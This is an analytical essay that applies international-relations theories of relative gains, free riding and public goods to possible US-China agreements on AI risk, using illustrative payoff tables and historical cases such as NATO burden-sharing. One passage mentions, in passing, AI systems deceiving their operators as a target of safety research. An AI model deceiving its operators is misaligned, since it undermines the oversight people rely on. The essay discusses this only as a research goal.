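Mastanduno concluded that relative gains influenced policy on aircraft and satellites but not on television. In the television case, officials who believed that governments should not choose which industries to support were strong enough to keep concern about relative gains from becoming policy. So a country's k may depend more on which officials win an argument than on fixed traits of the country.

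His cases come from the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet threat was fading. A supporter of the common-threat hypothesis would expect allies to start comparing gains then, so the cases are limited evidence of how allies behave when a common danger is at its height.

The FSX project went ahead on its new terms, as Grieco thought such projects could. He argued that states will cooperate if an agreement roughly preserves the existing balance of capabilities. Side payments can help. When members of the European Community linked their exchange rates in 1979, in an arrangement centered on the German mark, they gave Ireland and Italy subsidies to join. Escape clauses help too, because a state will risk more if it can leave or renegotiate when a gap becomes dangerous. Realists find institutions useful for this reason, since a disadvantaged partner can use them to complain and get the terms changed.

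Splitting gains equally can still change the balance between two states. If A has 100 units of capability and B has 50, and each gains 10, A goes from having twice as much as B to about 1.8 times as much. The gap in gains is zero in the formula, but A's proportional lead has shrunk. Before they could balance an AI agreement, the two governments would have to decide whether to share its benefits equally or preserve the ratio between their capabilities.

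### Washington and Beijing

The condition about long-term adversaries clearly holds. In February 2020 the American defense secretary, Mark Esper, named China first among America's main challengers in a new era of great power competition. *Great power competition as an anachronism* (2024), a paper from the American think tank Defense Priorities, warns that this outlook threatens joint work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Relative gains were also central to American foreign economic policy between 2016 and 2020, according to ISSF (2021), a forum for scholars of international security.

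Voters may also push states to compare gains. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, by Yeung and Quek, reports a survey experiment run during the trade war between the two countries. When both sides were gaining from trade, people wanted their own side to gain more than the other. But the experiment was about trade, so it is weak evidence of how people would compare gains if the alternative were a catastrophe.

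Declining power raises k mainly on the American side, if it does so at all. *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security* (2018) considers when a rising China might threaten a relatively declining United States, and argues that the danger is overstated because China has powerful neighbors to deal with. American officials who disagree will be more sensitive to gaps than a confident, rising China would be under Grieco's theory. An agreement that favored the United States could then be acceptable when one that favored China by the same amount would be impossible. But a Chinese government that thought it was falling behind in AI would have its own reason to worry, even if China's overall power were rising.

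The conditions about turning payoffs into power depend on what the two sides would actually exchange.

| Subject of an agreement | How easily a state could turn its gains into power |
|---|---|
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | With difficulty, though a report might reveal what a system can do |
| Methods for keeping AI systems under control | Fairly easily, since a more reliable system is also more useful to an army or a company |
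| Limits on AI development | Easily, since the limits could protect a leader's advantage or give a follower time to catch up |
| Access to advanced chips | Very easily, since the same chips can train civilian and military systems |

The incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 belongs in the first row. Grieco's theory predicts such an agreement between rivals with a high k. But an incident channel also takes little effort and doesn't require either side to slow down, so governments that fear cheating, or hope to leave the harder work to others, would choose it too.

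An agreement on chips or development limits would be a better test, and the usual reasons to expect cooperation are weaker there. Liberman (1996) argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that gaps in economic gains would not stop states from cooperating after the Cold War, partly because any one gap is less dangerous in a world with several great powers. Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell, two other critics of Grieco, also argued that the importance of gaps depends on circumstances such as the number of states and the cost of using force. With only two leading AI powers, neither can count on its dealings with others to make up for what it concedes to its rival. Lieshout's suggestion that states worry less about gaps when their capabilities are very different does not apply to two close competitors.

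Liberman added a risk that Grieco's formula leaves out. Economic conflict can make a rival more hostile, so a government that rejects a deal to keep its rival weak may face a somewhat weaker rival that is much more willing to fight.

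## The case that comparing gains matters only under certain conditions

Snidal and Powell agreed with Grieco that a state will sometimes reject a deal that benefits it because its partner would gain more, but they doubted that anarchy alone explains this. Each built a model to find the conditions under which it happens, and those conditions are specific enough to check against the case of AI.

### What comparing gains does to a prisoner's dilemma

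Snidal's 1991 model describes a state that gives a weight of r to the gap between its payoff and its partner's, and the remaining weight, 1 − r, to its own payoff. With only two states, this comes to

U = own payoff − r × partner's payoff

A state with r = 0 ignores its partner's payoff, and one with r = 1 cares only about the gap between their payoffs. Grieco's k measures the same thing on a different scale, where k = 1 corresponds to r = 0.5.

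The table below applies this to the earlier prisoner's dilemma between A and B. Each figure is the value A puts on an outcome.

| Outcome | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A presses on while B holds back | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both press on | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A holds back while B presses on | 1 | −1 | −3 |

At an r of 0.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation is harder to sustain. Joint restraint is worth only 0.5 more than a race, compared with 1 when states ignore gaps, and cheating on a partner that holds back brings in 2 more instead of 1. If the game repeats, a state must value each round at least 80 percent as much as the one before to keep its word, up from 50 percent without concern for gaps. At an r of 1, no amount of patience helps, because joint restraint is worth no more than a race.

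The problem remains even though the agreement treats the two states equally, because each state also has to consider the lead its partner would gain by cheating.

Snidal found that comparing gains does much less harm when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. This helps the common-threat hypothesis, because a shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the opening section's stag hunt, where a state got 3 if both held back and 2.5 if it pressed on alone, an r above 0.25 turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, where a state gets 10 if both hold back and only 2 if it races alone, r would have to be above 0.8, which corresponds to a k above 4. These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but in general, the worse it is to race alone, the more a state has to care about gaps before it races anyway.

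### Why the number of states matters

Most states have more than one possible rival. If a state compares its gain with the average gain of all the others, a deal with one partner is worth

own gain − r × partner's gain ÷ (number of states − 1)

The next table gives the value of two deals to a state with an r of 0.5. In the even deal, both partners gain 1. In the lopsided deal, the state gains 1 and its partner gains 4.

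| Number of states | Even deal | Lopsided deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

A state that would reject the lopsided deal in a world of two states signs it in a world of five, even though its partner still gains four times as much. The partner is now only one of four possible threats, so its gain matters less, and both partners pull ahead of the countries left out. A state that refuses such deals may fall behind those that accept them.

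The average is a reasonable yardstick only for a state that fears all the others about equally. When two evenly matched states are far ahead of everyone else, each has good reason to watch only the other, so the row for two states applies however many other countries exist. Snidal accepted this exception. He found that comparing gains obstructs cooperation between two actors, and may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are central to world politics.

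Other researchers thought even this was too optimistic. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that the result depends on two inaccurate assumptions, and objected to measuring gaps in absolute amounts. An objection that matters more for AI comes from a research project listed on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. According to the project, Snidal modeled two states that cooperate while others stay outside, and his conclusions fail for public goods with many actors.

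A small calculation shows why they might. Two states each lose 2 by holding back from dangerous AI work, and the lower risk is worth 3 to every country in the world. Each partner therefore gains 1 and each outsider gains 3. If there are no outsiders, a state with an r of 0.5 values this agreement at 0.5. One outsider brings the value down to zero, and nine bring it down to −0.4. Additional countries made the private deals in the table more attractive, but they make this agreement less attractive because they benefit without giving anything up. The value falls only if the two partners compare their gains with the rest of the world's, and it stays at 0.5 if they compare only with each other.

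### When a gain can be turned into force

In 1991, Snidal assumed that states care how their gains compare. The states in Powell's model from the same year care only about their own returns, but one may later use force against the other, and earlier gains affect who would win.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, A and B share an income of 100 equally, and each has an even chance of winning a war. The winner would take all 100, and fighting would cost each side c. Neither attacks, because each already has 50 and would expect only 50 − c from a war. The two then consider exchanging a technology that is worth 1 to A and 4 to B. It also has military uses and would raise B's chance of winning to 56 percent.

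If they make the exchange, B can expect 56 − c from attacking, which is more than 50 if c is below 6. The table leaves out the value of the technology itself.

| Cost of war to each side (c) | What B expects from attacking | What B has in peace | What A can expect after the exchange | Does A agree to the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 50 | 40, because B attacks | No |
| 20 | 36 | 50 | 50, because B does not attack | Yes |

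B might gain from its new strength without attacking. When c is 4, A could avoid war by handing over 2 of its 50, which would be much better than fighting. But A would then have lost 2 to get a technology worth 1, so it still does best to refuse the exchange.

Whether war was cheap or expensive, A wanted as much income as it could keep. But an observer who saw only A's decisions would conclude that it cared a great deal about gaps in the first case and not at all in the second. Powell concluded that the dispute between realists and institutionalists was largely about the constraints states face. When fighting is cheap enough to be a real option, cooperation breaks down as realists expect, but when fighting costs too much, cooperation becomes possible again.

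The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), written by a political scientist for students, explains this with an analogy from economics. Economists assume that a company in a crowded market and a monopolist both want to maximize profit, and they attribute the difference in their behavior to the market. On this view, a high value of Grieco's k is an effect of a state's environment, so a theory should explain it rather than start by assuming it.

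The possibility of force also weakens Axelrod's argument that repeated play can sustain cooperation. If cheating gives a state enough of a lead to conquer its victim, there are no later rounds in which to punish it, and, as the same post points out, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

According to Powell (1996), the risk of war also depends on how far the status quo differs from the distribution of power. When the two are close, a state could win little by force that it doesn't already have, so the costs of fighting deter it. A rising state that has less than it could win by force is closer to the point where an attack is worthwhile, and a small further gain may take it there. A side payment could then make both states safer by realigning the division with their power.

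In practice, nobody would know that the technology raised B's chances to exactly 56 percent. Relative gains are harder to assess than absolute ones, as *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) observed. A cautious government may refuse a deal that is safe in Powell's model because it can't rule out a larger shift.

### The 1993 exchange

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco answered his critics Powell and Snidal, and they replied. He was harder on Snidal, arguing that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal responded with an additional proof meant to show that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

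Grieco called Powell's model constructive, but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to gaps. That comes close to conceding that the cost of force is one source. Powell replied by discussing what theorists gain from modeling the differences between situations as differences in states' preferences or in their constraints. None of the three gave up his main position, but Powell and Snidal both presented their work as building on parts of realism as well as neoliberalism, so neither was claiming that realists had imagined the problem.

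Grieco's objection to Powell is serious in the case of AI. A state with a large lead could use it without going to war, for example by charging more for access to its systems or demanding trade concessions. Its rival would therefore have reason to worry about the gap even if neither side considered an attack.

### Is politics between states zero-sum?

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, James Fearon (2018) objected to treating politics between states as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. A state with an r of 1 sees the world this way. If two such states each waste 10 on weapons, neither has any reason for regret, because the gap between them is unchanged. An arms race can be tragic, as realists often describe it, only if both sides would be better off without it.

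A state that cared only about relative gains would be indifferent between a treaty that saved both countries and a catastrophe that destroyed both equally. Few people would say that any real government thinks this way.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* takes nearly the opposite view, following the political scientist Harrison Wagner. The post argues that anything important enough for states to fight over can be divided, and that a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed in 1962. India accepted less land than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed was a separate benefit.

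Both arguments can be right because they concern different things. The two countries could both avoid the damage of fighting over the valley, even though only one could have it. Likewise, the United States and China could both avoid an AI catastrophe, even though only one can be ahead in AI. An agreement that tries to prevent the catastrophe by slowing the leader down affects both the risk and the lead, so it is much harder to negotiate than a hotline.

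### Trade between enemies

If states always refused to help a rival grow stronger, they would trade very little with countries they expected to fight. Liberman tested this with two case studies, Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. Britain kept its market open to German goods while Germany was building a fleet to challenge the Royal Navy, and American companies were still selling Japan oil in the first half of 1941. Liberman saw this as support for his view that gaps in gains matter less when there are several great powers. Alliances can then shift, so a state that gives up trade with one rival can't be sure this will make it safer.

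Liberman also complained that earlier studies had failed to separate policies adopted for security from those adopted for prosperity, and so had exaggerated how much states seek relative gains. The same doubt applies to several of the trade disputes Grieco studied. But Liberman's cases are weak evidence about a world with two leading powers. Both trading relationships also ended in war, so a realist could reply that the governments should have worried more about relative gains than they did.

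Some trade between states continues even after they go to war with each other. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examined seven pairs of states since 1870, testing statistically for a break in the trend of trade when war began. In most cases war had no significant effect on trade, though it sometimes caused a temporary decline. If states put relative gains first, at least one side should have ended the trade.

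Mariya Grinberg's *Trade in War* argues that governments at war decide product by product whether to trade with the enemy, based on how quickly the enemy could turn its gains into military strength and how much revenue they would lose by stopping.

| | Enemy can use the gains quickly | Enemy can use the gains only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping would cost a lot of revenue** | Trade continues | Trade continues |
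| **Stopping would cost little revenue** | Trade stops | Trade continues |

A state can ignore, for now, a gain that its enemy can't use before the war ends, because that gain won't affect who wins. This is close to Powell's reasoning. It is a problem for AI agreements because some gains could be used quickly. An army could use a new technique as soon as its engineers could install it, whereas a new chip factory would take years to have any effect.

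In James Morrow's 1997 model, the state that gains less can respond by spending some of its gain on weapons, an option Grieco had neglected. If trade gives A 1 and B 4, and B spends a tenth of its gain on its forces, A can match that with 0.4 and still keep 0.6. A would have to spend its entire gain only if B spent a quarter of its own. Governments seldom devote that much of their income to the military in peacetime, so Morrow argued that concern with relative gains should not block trade even between rivals.

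Trade may also change how much rivals want to arm. In a later model, *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017), two adversaries that start with a similar enough mix of resources spend less on conflict once they trade. If their mixes differ too much, trade can lead one of them to arm more and may not leave both better off.

Both models suit goods such as grain and cars better than AI. A state that earns money from trade has to choose between spending it on weapons and spending it on other things, but the same AI technique can serve both purposes. A rival may not be able to buy anything that offsets the advantage.

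### Who compares gains, and when

Unlike historical cases, experiments can vary a partner or a payoff while holding much else constant. In *Motivations for choice* (Rousseau, 2002), students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia considered a trade agreement that would bring small economic gains to the United States and major ones to another country. Each person was randomly assigned Russia, China, Japan or Canada as the partner. People were more likely to support the agreement when the partner was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan.

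Rousseau found that concern for relative gains varied with people's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Some people followed another rule, such as fairness. Others focused on relative gains when they stood to win something and on absolute gains when they stood to lose something. That pattern favors the common-threat hypothesis, because an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe is mainly about avoiding losses. It also suggests that governments may compare gains more if they come to see the agreement as a contest for leadership in AI.

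The trade question is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Yeung and Quek point out, it varied the partner but not the size of the gap. People may have disliked a deal with Japan for reasons unrelated to how much Japan would gain. Yeung and Quek also describe an experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro that varied the distribution of gains, whether the partner was rich or poor, and whether it was an ally or an enemy. Americans most favored restricting trade when their country lost ground to a wealthy enemy.

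In a third experiment, Mutz and Kim held American job gains constant and varied the policy's effect on jobs in the partner country. The partner's gains or losses made no difference to support for the policy in the sample as a whole. But people who saw trade as a zero-sum contest for jobs, or who scored high on a measure of preference for some groups dominating others, were less willing to support a policy that also helped the partner.

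Yeung and Quek also found that when the partner would lose from a trade policy, concern for the partner offset people's wish to come out ahead, even if the partner was China. Grieco's formula implies the reverse, since it counts a rival's loss in a state's favor. But officials responsible for national security may feel less sympathy for a rival's losses than the ordinary citizens Yeung and Quek studied.

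### What the conditions imply for two leading AI powers

Snidal's condition supports Grieco's argument here, because the United States and China are each other's main rival in AI. Bringing more governments into the agreement would not change this as long as the two kept watching each other's gains.

Powell's condition favors cooperation between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. In the example above, B already had half of the income, so it could gain at most another 50 by winning. If war costs each side more than 50, B will not attack even if it is certain to win. In a nuclear war, the United States and China could easily each lose more than they could hope to gain. As long as that holds, an ordinary gap in the benefits of an AI agreement gives neither side a reason to attack.

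AI could make war more attractive by reducing an attacker's losses. A state might use it to improve its missile defenses or to find the submarines and mobile launchers its rival relies on to strike back. If the cost of war in the example fell from 200 to 20, B would attack once its chance of winning rose above 70 percent. The same systems could also raise that chance. Even imperfect systems, or the prospect of future ones, could make a rival more suspicious of sharing AI technology.

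Making attack easier does not always leave states worse off, though. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As the advantage shifts from defense to offense, the states' welfare follows a U shape. It is highest when defense has a large advantage, lowest somewhere in between, and higher again when offense has a large advantage. This result concerns states' overall welfare, so it doesn't contradict Powell's point that a partner's gains are more threatening when war costs little.

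If both conditions are right, the two governments should be most willing to cooperate where an agreement does not affect either side's ability to retaliate. For instance, they could share warnings about AI-assisted biological attacks while refusing to exchange methods that would also help track submarines. Limits on the most capable systems would be harder to agree on, because each government would have to judge how those systems might eventually affect its deterrent.

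Nuclear weapons do not deter every use of force, either. Pakistan has used militant groups to attack India while relying on its nuclear weapons to discourage a full-scale response, and North Korea shelled a South Korean island in 2010, after testing nuclear devices. A state with better AI could use cyberattacks in a similar way. Its rival would then have reason to compare gains even if both were sure neither would start a nuclear war.

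## The case that free riding is the real obstacle

Even if two rival governments never compared their gains, they could do too little about a shared danger because each hoped the other would do the work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this kind of free riding as one reason for underinvestment in AI safety.

### Why large groups fail and small ones do better

The American economist Mancur Olson explained free riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose every $100 spent on a campaign against a new tax saves each of a town's 1,000 shopkeepers $2. Together they save $2,000, but a shopkeeper who spends $100 alone loses $98. Nobody pays, even though everyone wants the campaign. Unions get around this problem by making membership compulsory and governments by collecting taxes, but no authority can tax states.

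Now suppose one shopkeeper owns a chain that would save $150. She will pay the $100 herself, and the other 999 will benefit without paying. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

The United States and China each have so much at stake that either would provide some protection against an AI catastrophe even if nobody else did. Olson's logic therefore predicts that they will do something, but too little.

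### Who pays when one state has more to lose

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) models how allies would divide such a burden. In the model, each ally keeps adding protection until the next unit would cost more than it is worth to that ally, ignoring what the unit is worth to the others.

Suppose rival states A and B face the same AI danger, and a unit of safety work costs 7 and protects both, whichever state does it. A has twice as much to lose, so each unit is worth twice as much to A as to B. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

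| Unit of safety work | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 3rd | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 4th | 6 | 3 | 9 |

If each acted alone, A would do three units and B would do one. But once A has done three, a further unit is worth only 3 to B, so B does nothing. A pays 21 for protection worth 38, which leaves it with 17, while B gets protection worth 19 for free. A therefore ends up with less than B, even though it gets two-thirds of the benefit.

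A and B also stop too soon. The fourth unit would cost 7 and be worth 6 to A and 3 to B, so neither will buy it alone, even though it is worth 9 to them together. If they split the cost of every unit two to one, in line with what each gains, A would pay about 4.7 for the fourth and B about 2.3, and both would agree to it. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended this kind of cost sharing, and thought that lecturing small allies about fairness would do no good.

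One state might value protection more than another because it is larger or because it is more exposed. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that if two allies have equal incomes but one is more worried about the enemy, the worried one will pay a share of the cost that exceeds its share of the benefit. It also can't easily threaten to stop paying, because it would suffer most if it did.

They allowed for an exception in all-out war or extreme insecurity, when a country may want so much protection that it doesn't cut back as its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilized. A severe enough AI danger might have the same effect, in which case free riding would be worst when governments were only moderately worried.

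Their model also implies that mistrust among allies can help deter a common enemy, because allies that suspect each other keep larger armies in case they fall out. Rivalry could similarly increase AI safety research if states expected an advantage from more reliable systems, but it would not encourage them to slow AI development.

### The evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on the 14 NATO members with armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defense, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share of it spent on defense was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal was one exception, spending 7.7 percent despite having one of the smallest economies.

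The best support comes from shared supply depots and pipelines, the one part of NATO's budget that members paid for in fixed, negotiated percentages, so that any addition cost every member something. In 1960 the United States had about 63 percent of the members' combined income and accounted for about 74 percent of their military spending, but paid only 37 percent of these shared costs. The smaller members had another reason to contribute, though, because much of the construction was in continental Europe and the host countries kept it.

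Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, object that the main comparison proves little because the United States had interests all over the world and would have spent more than Denmark even if NATO had never existed. They also report that later work by other researchers found the correlation had shrunk to about 0.1 by 1975.

So Plümper and Neumayer looked at changes in spending instead. For 12 of the smaller allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how strongly each ally's military spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when Soviet spending was outpacing American spending. A response of 1 means the ally matched the growth in full. They counted an ally as a free rider if its two responses added up to less than 1.

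By this measure every ally except Portugal was a free rider, although the result for West Germany changed in one check. West Germany scored about 0.6, Norway 0.5 and Belgium slightly below zero. An ally's location predicted how much it free-rode, but the size of its economy did not. Leaving out Portugal, which was a dictatorship for most of the period, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea free-rode less, with a correlation of −0.72.

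That is a correlation across only 11 countries, and the method cannot detect an ally that started out contributing very little and then kept pace. The correlation still supports the idea that exposed states do more. Exposure isn't the only factor, since Zeckhauser recalled in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that the United States paid far more than its allies even though the Soviet Union threatened it less.

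Some of what looks like free riding may be a contribution in another form. In *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, Lanoszka argues that European allies weren't tempted to free ride as a first resort during the Cold War, and that if they appear to do so now, it is because they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in a bargain with the United States. Similarly, a country that spent nothing on AI safety research but had agreed not to build the most dangerous systems would be contributing a great deal.

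People may also free ride less than the theory predicts. In *Brothers in Arms* (2010), an experiment on alliances, participants contributed much more against an outside enemy than self-interest alone would suggest, even without repeated play or contact with one another. Their solidarity could disappear once the enemy was gone. But expecting to fight over the spoils later did not discourage them from contributing, which is hard to reconcile with Grieco's view that partners hold back because they may become enemies.

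### When one effort is enough and when every effort counts

So far, protection has depended on the sum of everyone's efforts. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that it may instead depend on the smallest effort, as with a chain that breaks at its weakest link, or on the largest, as when many people search for a cure and only one has to find it. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems this way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In the table, A makes 8 units of effort and B makes 2. The examples are Barrett's, as retold in Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009).

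| Protection depends on | Protection now | If A does 1 more | If B does 1 more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | 10 | 11 | 11 | Slowing climate change |
| The weakest effort | 2 | 2 | 3 | Eradicating polio |
| The best effort | 8 | 9 | 8 | Diverting an asteroid |

Published AI safety research is close to the best-effort case. Once one laboratory publishes a method for detecting that a system is deceiving its operators, nobody else has to discover it. The fit isn't perfect, because researchers build on each other's results, so their efforts partly add up.

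In the best-effort case, the state with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and the others can free ride completely without leaving anyone unprotected. But several capable states may each wait for another to go first, or the one that acts may stop at what is worthwhile for itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that safety may be underfunded for this reason and proposes an international project to pool contributions and publish the results. It expects the governments that worry most about the risk, such as the American and British ones, to take the lead, as Olson and Zeckhauser's model would predict.

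Preventing a dangerous release is closer to the weakest-effort case, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer able to build such a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy and run them, and other developers can't undo the release, however careful they are.

When protection depends on the weakest effort, a state gains little from free riding in the narrow sense, because cutting its own effort lowers its own protection and no other state can make up the difference. Hirshleifer found that people come closer to providing enough of a public good in this case than when efforts add up, and that they fall further short when only the best effort counts. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on everyone doing their part. Laboratory experiments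 in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) agreed with these predictions.

Protection may still be poor. Suppose that in the earlier example, each unit works only if A and B both pay 7 for it. B will pay for one unit, which is worth 8 to it, but not for a second, which is worth 6. A would pay for up to three, but anything it spends beyond the first is wasted, so B, the state with less to lose, now determines how well both are protected.

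A could address this by paying B. With three units each, B would pay 21 for protection worth 19, leaving it 3 worse off than with one unit. If A gave B slightly more than 3, B would agree, and A would end up with almost 14 instead of 9. So money spent on the least careful state can do more good than money spent at home, though this is rarely true when the money funds research that the richer state could do just as well itself.

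Adding more states also improves or weakens protection, depending on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that protection improves when efforts add up, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can provide it easily. If protection instead depends on the weakest effort, it gets worse as the group grows, since someone in the group is more likely to find care very difficult. The spread of advanced AI to more countries could therefore help safety research while making a dangerous release harder to prevent.

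The weakest-effort case also has many stable outcomes, including one in which nobody acts because nobody expects anyone else to. This is the trust problem of the stag hunt. A developer that releases a model early also saves itself trouble, wins customers, and may gain ground on a rival country. Barrett has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, which covers agreements about what states should not do, and an agreement not to release dangerous models fits that category as much as the weakest-effort one.

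### Telling free riding from comparing gains

A pure free rider and a state that compares gains would respond differently to the same offers.

| Situation | Free rider | State that compares gains |
|---|---|---|
| Its partner does more at its own expense | Glad, and may do less itself | Glad only if the effort doesn't make the partner too strong |
| Its partner would gain more from an agreement | Indifferent to the gap | May refuse because of the gap |
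| Its partner offers to pay the whole cost | Accepts | May still refuse |
| Its partner will act only if it acts too | May start contributing | Contributes only if the resulting gap is acceptable |

The third row suggests the clearest test. Suppose the United States offered to pay for a joint AI testing laboratory that would make both countries safer but teach American engineers more than Chinese ones. If China were only free riding, it would send its engineers at once. If it declined, even with good safeguards for its secrets, concern about relative gains would better explain its refusal.

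Another sign that a state cares about gaps is that it spends money to stop its rival from benefiting. In the first example, A does three units of safety work and is left with 17 whether or not it shares the results, as long as B's systems are no danger to A. If A keeps the results secret, B has to do its own work and is left with 1 instead of 19. A state that ignores gaps would have no reason for secrecy, but with a k of 0.5 in Grieco's formula, A values publishing at 16 and secrecy at 25. In reality, A would have a reason to publish, because an accident in B could harm it too. Secrecy also may not be aimed at the rival state, since companies keep research from competitors at home. But the American restrictions on chip sales in 2022 are hard to explain as free riding, since they cost American firms money and shifted no burden onto China.

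Free riders should also cut spending on safety research when a rival does more, whereas states competing for the lead should try to match any work that could make their systems more capable. Researchers could check this as Plümper and Neumayer did for military budgets, though they would need several years of reliable figures from both countries.

None of these tests works well for restraint, since either motive could lead a state to keep building while its rival slows down. An agreement makes the motives even harder to tell apart, because a state that breaks a promise to contribute is both free riding and cheating. The two problems often appear together in AI research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, finds that papers on this subject largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, and that they disagree mainly about whether developers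 and states can make promises to cooperate credible and enforceable.

### Are the real losers at home?

Climate change is the standard example of free riding between states, but Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that the main struggle is inside each country, between those who would lose from climate policy and those who would gain. A coal company, for example, fights a carbon tax whatever other countries are doing. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for free riding weak considering how widely scholars rely on the idea.

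They reasoned that if free riding were the main obstacle, governments would make their policies depend on what others did, and would do little without a treaty to stop free riders. Their review supported neither expectation.

In their reply, *Comment* (2023), Kennard and Schnakenberg pointed out that standard models of collective action don't imply either of these things. In the example of A and B, A does three units of work with no treaty, and B does less because A does more, which is the reverse of reciprocity. Finding that some countries act alone and don't copy each other therefore can't refute the theory. Aklin and Mildenberger answered in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023) that positive evidence was still missing.

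Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the models. But if free riding is compatible with both action and inaction, as their defense implies, then the fact that a government has done little about a danger is no evidence of free riding. Supporters of the free-riding explanation have to show that the government would have done more if others had done less, which is much harder to establish.

The two explanations can also be combined. Olson and Zeckhauser take as given how much each state values protection and what protection costs, but domestic conflict helps determine both. Olson's logic also helps explain who wins that conflict, because a few companies that each stand to lose billions can organize more easily than millions of people who would each become slightly safer.

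AI raises the same issue. Limits on training the most capable models would fall on a few developers and the chip makers and data center owners who supply them. A ministry of industry or defense might see a limit as a loss even if the government's leadership as a whole saw it as a gain. The losers may not always be as united as coal companies are, because a large developer might welcome expensive rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

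*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a case that fits the domestic explanation. A 2023 American order required companies building powerful models to share safety information with the government, and that oversight disappeared when a new administration took office in 2025. The change followed an election, not a new Chinese effort that the United States could free ride on. But domestic opponents can also argue that regulation would help China. An official who repeats this argument may be worried about relative gains, or may find it more persuasive than saying the rules would cost American companies money.

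## How unequal exposure and responsibility change the bargain

A government has to know what an agreement is worth to it before it can compare that gain with its rival's or try to leave the work to others. That value depends on how exposed the government is to the danger and how much of the danger it has to stop causing.

### A model of unequal exposure

Suppose joint action cuts the chance of an AI disaster by p. A state that would lose D in the disaster, and pays c toward preventing it, gains

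pD − c

Suppose acting together lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points (p = 0.1). State A would lose 60 in the disaster and state B would lose 100, and each gives up 2 to take part. A's expected net gain is 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 4, and B's is 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8.

A signs the deal if it looks only at its own gain. Grieco's formula subtracts k times the gap between the two states' payoffs from a state's own payoff, so if A's k is 1.5, A values the deal at 4 − 1.5 × 4 = −2 and refuses. Both states give up the same amount and end up safer, so A refuses only because their exposure differs.

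A small side payment from B solves this, because each unit paid raises A's gain by 1 and narrows the gap by 2. If B pays 0.5, A gains 4.5 and B gains 7.5. A then values the deal at 4.5 − 1.5 × 3 = 0, the lowest value it would accept. Even if B also had a k of 1.5, it could pay up to 3.5 before it preferred no deal.

That leaves a lot of room for haggling, and A has a reason to hide how little it would accept. If A convinced B that A would lose only 50 in the disaster, A would appear to need a payment of about 1.1 instead of 0.5. A government that hopes for compensation may therefore play down a danger it privately takes seriously.

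### What a state gains by leaving the danger alone

Suppose a disaster would leave A 60 worse off and B 100 worse off, so that A would gain 40 relative to B. The chance of disaster is 20 percent without an agreement and 10 percent with one. Without the agreement, A expects to lose 12 and B expects to lose 20, a difference of 8. With it, the expected losses fall to 6 and 10, and the difference shrinks to 4. A can therefore expect to do 4 better relative to B if the danger is left alone.

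Only an extreme government would act on this when the disaster is large. At a k of 1.5, A's loss of 60 cancels the value it puts on gaining 40 relative to B, so A would not care whether the disaster happened. Above 1.5, A would welcome the disaster. A government with a k between 1 and 1.5 would rather avoid the disaster, but not enough to give up 2 for the agreement.

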